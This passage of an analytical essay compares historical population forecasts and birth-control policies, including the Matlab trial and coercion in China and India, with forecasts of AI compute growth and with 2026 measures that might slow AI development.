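The price of an answer depends on the number of calculations, the cost of each one and the seller's profit. The formula already includes cheaper hardware, under computing per dollar, and many of the advances that let a smaller model do the same work, under algorithmic efficiency. A lower profit margin reduces the price without improving any model. The 13-fold figure also concerns the cost of running models, whereas effective compute concerns training them.

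Prices can still help researchers estimate one of the existing factors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study that divided the fall in prices by the fall in hardware costs, using only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices. The result was an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

### What AI forecasts lack

Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are already alive, but most of the computing power that AI companies will use in three years hasn't been built yet. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will provide 38% of next year's computing power and about 6% of the total in three years. Chips on order and data centres under construction make the next year or two easier to forecast. Forecasters have no similar information about how quickly researchers will find better algorithms.

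Starting data are also much worse for AI than for population. Nigeria's expected population was 40% above the 1991 census count, a very large error in demography. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of past yearly progress in AI software range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers have few models to compare over long periods because developers are secretive and tests become saturated.

The components of AI progress aren't independent, either. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main improvements to language models since 2012. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

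Some efficiency gains also depend on how much compute a developer uses. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the rule for balancing model size against data, which both help more at larger scales, account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured in logarithms.

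If that is right, a cut in spending would slow efficiency gains too. In the illustration, suppose the threefold efficiency gain came entirely from using 3.5 times as much compute each year. When spending growth drops to 1.2-fold, compute grows only 1.7-fold, and if the relationship between compute and efficiency held, efficiency would grow about 1.6-fold. Effective compute would then grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

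That is probably too pessimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and extrapolated across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI also notes that AI kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain. But even partial dependence weakens a major advantage of the component method, because errors in spending and efficiency would tend to add up instead of cancelling out.

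### Ranges for AI forecasts

Stoto's method requires only a past forecast, the outcome and the time between them, so it also works for AI. A forecast that METR's time horizon would double every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 gives 6 hours 40 minutes for November 2026. The latest figure is about 40 hours. The forecast implied 3.3-fold growth a year, but actual growth was about ninefold, so the annual growth factor was 2.8 times the one forecast.

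A forecaster who now extends the recent tenfold yearly growth would expect a horizon of 400 hours in a year. If the typical error is a factor of 2.8 a year in either direction, the two-thirds range would be about 140 to 1,100 hours. After two years it would be about 500 to 31,000 hours, or roughly three months to fifteen years of full-time work. These ranges only illustrate the method, because a single miss can't establish the typical error.

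The January projection of a little under 20 hours was also too low, but it missed the same acceleration, so it adds only weak confirmation. Simply raising the next forecast to correct for these misses would be risky, because the Census Bureau's projections were too high after its forecasters adjusted to the baby boom. An AI forecaster should instead widen the range in both directions.

Researchers could build a longer record without waiting for new forecasts. The National Research Council suggests testing simple rules, such as constant growth, on past data. Ho and colleagues did this for one date, extending the trend in a combined measure of AI ability forward from September 2024. Their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low, even though they had deliberately chosen a difficult starting point, just before reasoning models arrived.

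They also tested whether their measure could detect a new acceleration quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations without acceleration. A forecaster who revised the trend after every alarm would often make a good forecast worse.

Repeating the test from every past month, for chips and training compute as well as test scores, would give many more errors. But many of those errors would overlap, and nearly all would come from years when investment in AI was growing quickly. The resulting ranges could still be too narrow for a year when investment fell.

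## Deliberate efforts to slow growth

A forecast of runaway growth can fail because people believe it and act on it. Von Foerster and two colleagues hoped for this when they published the 1960 equation. They wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to regulate births. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Suggestions at the time included laws, heavy taxes on larger families and an end to tax deductions. The researchers considered the right population size a secondary question, because the hard part was finding any way to hold it constant.

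World fertility is now 2.3 children per woman, close to what they asked for. It is much less clear how much policy contributed to this.

### What population policy achieved

Governments began trying to slow population growth before the famous warnings about it. According to *Population control policies and fertility convergence* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2017), India started the first national programme in 1952, and by 1976 forty countries with 58% of the world's people had policies to lower fertility. But incomes, schooling and child survival were changing too, so a fall in births after a programme began doesn't show that the programme caused it.

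The best-known test took place in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, studied 141 villages there. From 1977, in half of them, an educated local woman visited each married woman of childbearing age every two weeks and offered free contraceptives. The other villages had only the usual government services. The programme covered one continuous area next to the comparison villages, so assignment was not random. But Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women’s health*, points out that the two areas had been very similar beforehand.

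By 1980 the total fertility rate was 5.1 in the programme villages and 6.7 in the others. Joshi and Schultz put the extra decline in fertility by 1982 at about 15%. By the long-run growth formula, that lowers annual population growth by about 0.6 percentage points, which is a large effect but far too small to stop growth of over 2%.

Over their lifetimes, women in the programme area had 0.5 to 0.7 fewer children than women in the comparison villages. This is much less than the gap of 1.6 in 1980, partly because many women used the contraceptives to space their children further apart. By 2005 fertility was below three children per woman in both areas, according to *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh*. By then the government had extended similar services to the rest of the country, so the comparison villages no longer showed what would have happened without such services.

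In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, Pritchett (1994) argued that access to contraception explains very little of the difference in fertility between countries. Pritchett took surveys that asked women how many children they wanted and recalculated each country's fertility rate without the births beyond that number. This desired rate accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual rate. Women may say they wanted the children they already have, which alone would produce such a match, but the result barely changed when Pritchett corrected for this using their answers about future births.

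Pritchett did not consider Matlab a counterexample, because few countries could copy it. A woman there could have received more than 300 visits, and the basic services cost over eight dollars per woman, or about 5% of GDP per person.

Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) soon replied to the paper in *The Impact of Population Policies*. They agreed that social and economic change mattered, but disputed the claim that family planning programmes had only a small effect. *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility* later used a different definition of unwanted births to examine 44 countries, and found that falls in unwanted fertility had contributed at least as much to the overall decline in fertility as falls in wanted fertility.

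Governments also tried to change how many children people wanted, with slogans such as India's "A small family is a happy family". If such a campaign succeeded, Pritchett's method would attribute the result to parents' wishes rather than policy. De Silva and Tenreyro calculate that women now have about two fewer children than women in equally rich countries had in 1960, and think these campaigns are the best explanation. *The Fall in Global Fertility* (2020) concludes that the decline would have been much more gradual without policy. That seems plausible, although no statistical method can fully separate the campaigns from everything else spreading at the same time.

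### Coercion in China and India

China is the most extreme case. Its fertility halved in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began in 1980, but the government was already running a campaign called "Later, Longer, Fewer". The campaign set minimum ages for marriage, required several years between births and limited most families to two or three children. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) cites one estimate that the campaign caused about half of the decline and another that it caused about 30%.

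The one-child policy seems to have added much less. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) compared the country with a "synthetic China", a weighted mix of countries that had resembled it in fertility, income and schooling. The comparison suggests that fertility would have followed a similar path after 1979 without the one-child rule. A *Formal comment* on the study objects that it switched to a new comparison in 1979, which hides the continuing effect of birth limits as a whole. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show how much the one-child rule itself contributed.

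The table gives total fertility rates from UN estimates that Lam reproduces.

| Country | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Thailand | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| India | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Thailand never limited family size by law, yet by 1990 its fertility was lower than China's. The popular claim that China's one-child policy prevented 400 million births assumes that fertility would otherwise have stayed at its earlier, higher level. Many forecasters of runaway growth made the same mistake.

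A population forecast helped bring about China's one-child policy. In 1979 the missile scientist Song Jian and a colleague presented six computer projections to a symposium on population. By 1980 Song was warning officials that China could have more than 4 billion people by about 2100, according to the American Institute for Economic Research. Susan Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), an anthropologist's account, describes how Song had adapted work done for the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*.

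A population must grow by almost 1.2% a year to go from 1 billion people to 4 billion in 120 years. By the long-run formula, that requires about three children per woman for the whole period. China's fertility was already below three and had been falling steeply.

China's efforts to limit births caused severe suffering, much of it before 1980. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) describes local officials who kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions. They threatened to deny extra babies the registration that gave access to rations and schooling. Babiarz, Ma and colleagues estimate in *The Limits and Consequences of Population Policy* that the campaign of the 1970s also left about 200,000 girls "missing", because some parents who wanted sons killed or neglected their daughters.

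In India, officials enforced sterilisation targets during the 1975–77 state of emergency. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, and officials threatened many of them with the loss of pay, rations or housing. Yet India's fertility fell by 0.4 children per woman between 1975 and 1980, the same amount as in the previous five years.

Officials had some grounds for concern. In China, for example, the large generation born in the 1960s was about to start having children. But both governments did lasting harm to speed up a decline that had already begun.

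### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast is *self-defeating* if people act on it and so prevent the outcome. If a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home, few fall ill and the warning looks exaggerated. A forecast that was simply wrong looks the same afterwards, so any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim credit for preventing it. Ehrlich came close to doing this in 2015, when he told Retro Report that he had meant to raise awareness and had succeeded.

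Several kinds of evidence can distinguish a forecast that failed because people acted on its warning from one that was wrong anyway. The response must have come after the warning, been large enough to explain the miss, and affected the quantity the forecaster got wrong. Places that ignored the warning should have suffered what it predicted. It also helps if the forecaster said beforehand what would happen if people acted.

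The warning in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* probably didn't prevent the famines he predicted. World population growth peaked in 1963, five years before the book came out. If the warning had prevented famine by reducing births, there would have been fewer people in 1980 than Ehrlich expected. But the growth rate he assumed gives about 4.4 billion for that year, almost exactly the actual population. Ehrlich was wrong about food, and plant breeders had developed the new wheat and rice before he published. By 1976, only a fifth of the countries in Africa and the Middle East had policies to lower fertility, yet those regions did not suffer famine on anything like the predicted scale. Ehrlich had also written that it was already too late to prevent a large rise in the death rate, so he can't say that action prevented it.

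Earlier warnings are more likely to have helped prevent the famines they predicted, because fear of food shortages helped persuade foundations and governments to pay for plant breeding. Famine forecasts as a group were therefore probably self-defeating to some extent.

The 1960 equation was a plain error, since population could not have kept up with it even at the birth rates of the time.

### Attempts to slow AI

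Some of the measures that people proposed or adopted in 2026 could slow AI, but none has visibly done so yet.

| Measure | What it could slow | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Release of new models, if an audit finds problems | None visible |
| US export controls on chips | Growth of computing power in China | Fewer advanced chips for Chinese companies, but no visible effect on the world total |
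| Limits on data-centre construction | Growth of installed computing power | Local delays |
| An agreed slowdown | Training compute and AI research | No agreement exists |
| Public opposition | Any of these, through laws, permits and customers | Little sign of it in federal policy |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

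These deadlines don't limit spending, computing power or the size of a training run. A company could meet all of them and grow as fast as before, unless an audit led it to delay a model. Companies have also kept earlier promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored them on their 2023 commitments, and the highest score was OpenAI's 83%.

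The government was not trying to slow AI. President Trump promised not to "stifle" it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

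Export controls on AI chips mainly change who gets them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. As long as demand exceeds supply, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy goes to someone else, so the controls do little to slow worldwide growth.

Limits on construction could reduce the installed stock of AI computing power, but only if they were widespread. If governments had blocked a tenth of the capacity added in the latest year, the stock would have grown 2.4-fold instead of 2.6-fold, doubling about every 9.3 months instead of 8.7. If they had blocked half, it would have grown 1.8-fold, doubling about every 14 months. Developers can usually build elsewhere, so blocking half would require many governments to act at once.

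Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the AI industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". But Anthropic is still rapidly increasing its spending on computing. In its draft share prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Much of the American public would like AI to slow down. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The US government does not want a slowdown, which is the reverse of what happened in China and India, where governments wanted slower population growth and families resisted.

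### Couples and companies

An AI company can stop a training run in a day. The boards of a few such companies could therefore slow AI far more quickly than governments could change how many children hundreds of millions of couples decide to have.

But AI companies have much stronger reasons not to slow down alone. A couple with two children lose little if their neighbours have five, so small families could spread without any agreement. A company that pauses may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and its rivals would buy the chips it gave up. OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of the world's AI computing power, so a pause by those two would barely affect the total. To slow growth much, an agreement would have to include the other large American companies and probably Chinese ones.

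Each party would also want proof that the others were complying. Governments could count births, at least roughly, but outsiders can't reliably measure training compute, and the accord's published deadlines don't require companies to report it. A mechanism like the one von Foerster and colleagues wanted can't work unless someone measures the quantity it controls. Even a strict limit on computing power would leave companies free to improve their algorithms.

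If AI growth slows in the next few years, supporters of these measures will probably claim the credit, and critics will say the forecasts of rapid growth were wrong. The price of renting AI chips could help settle the argument. If limits on construction caused the slowdown, computing power would be scarce and rents would rise. Rents would fall if companies had agreed to train less or if investors had lost interest. Researchers could tell those two causes apart by comparing companies inside the agreement with those outside it, because a loss of investor confidence would slow both groups.
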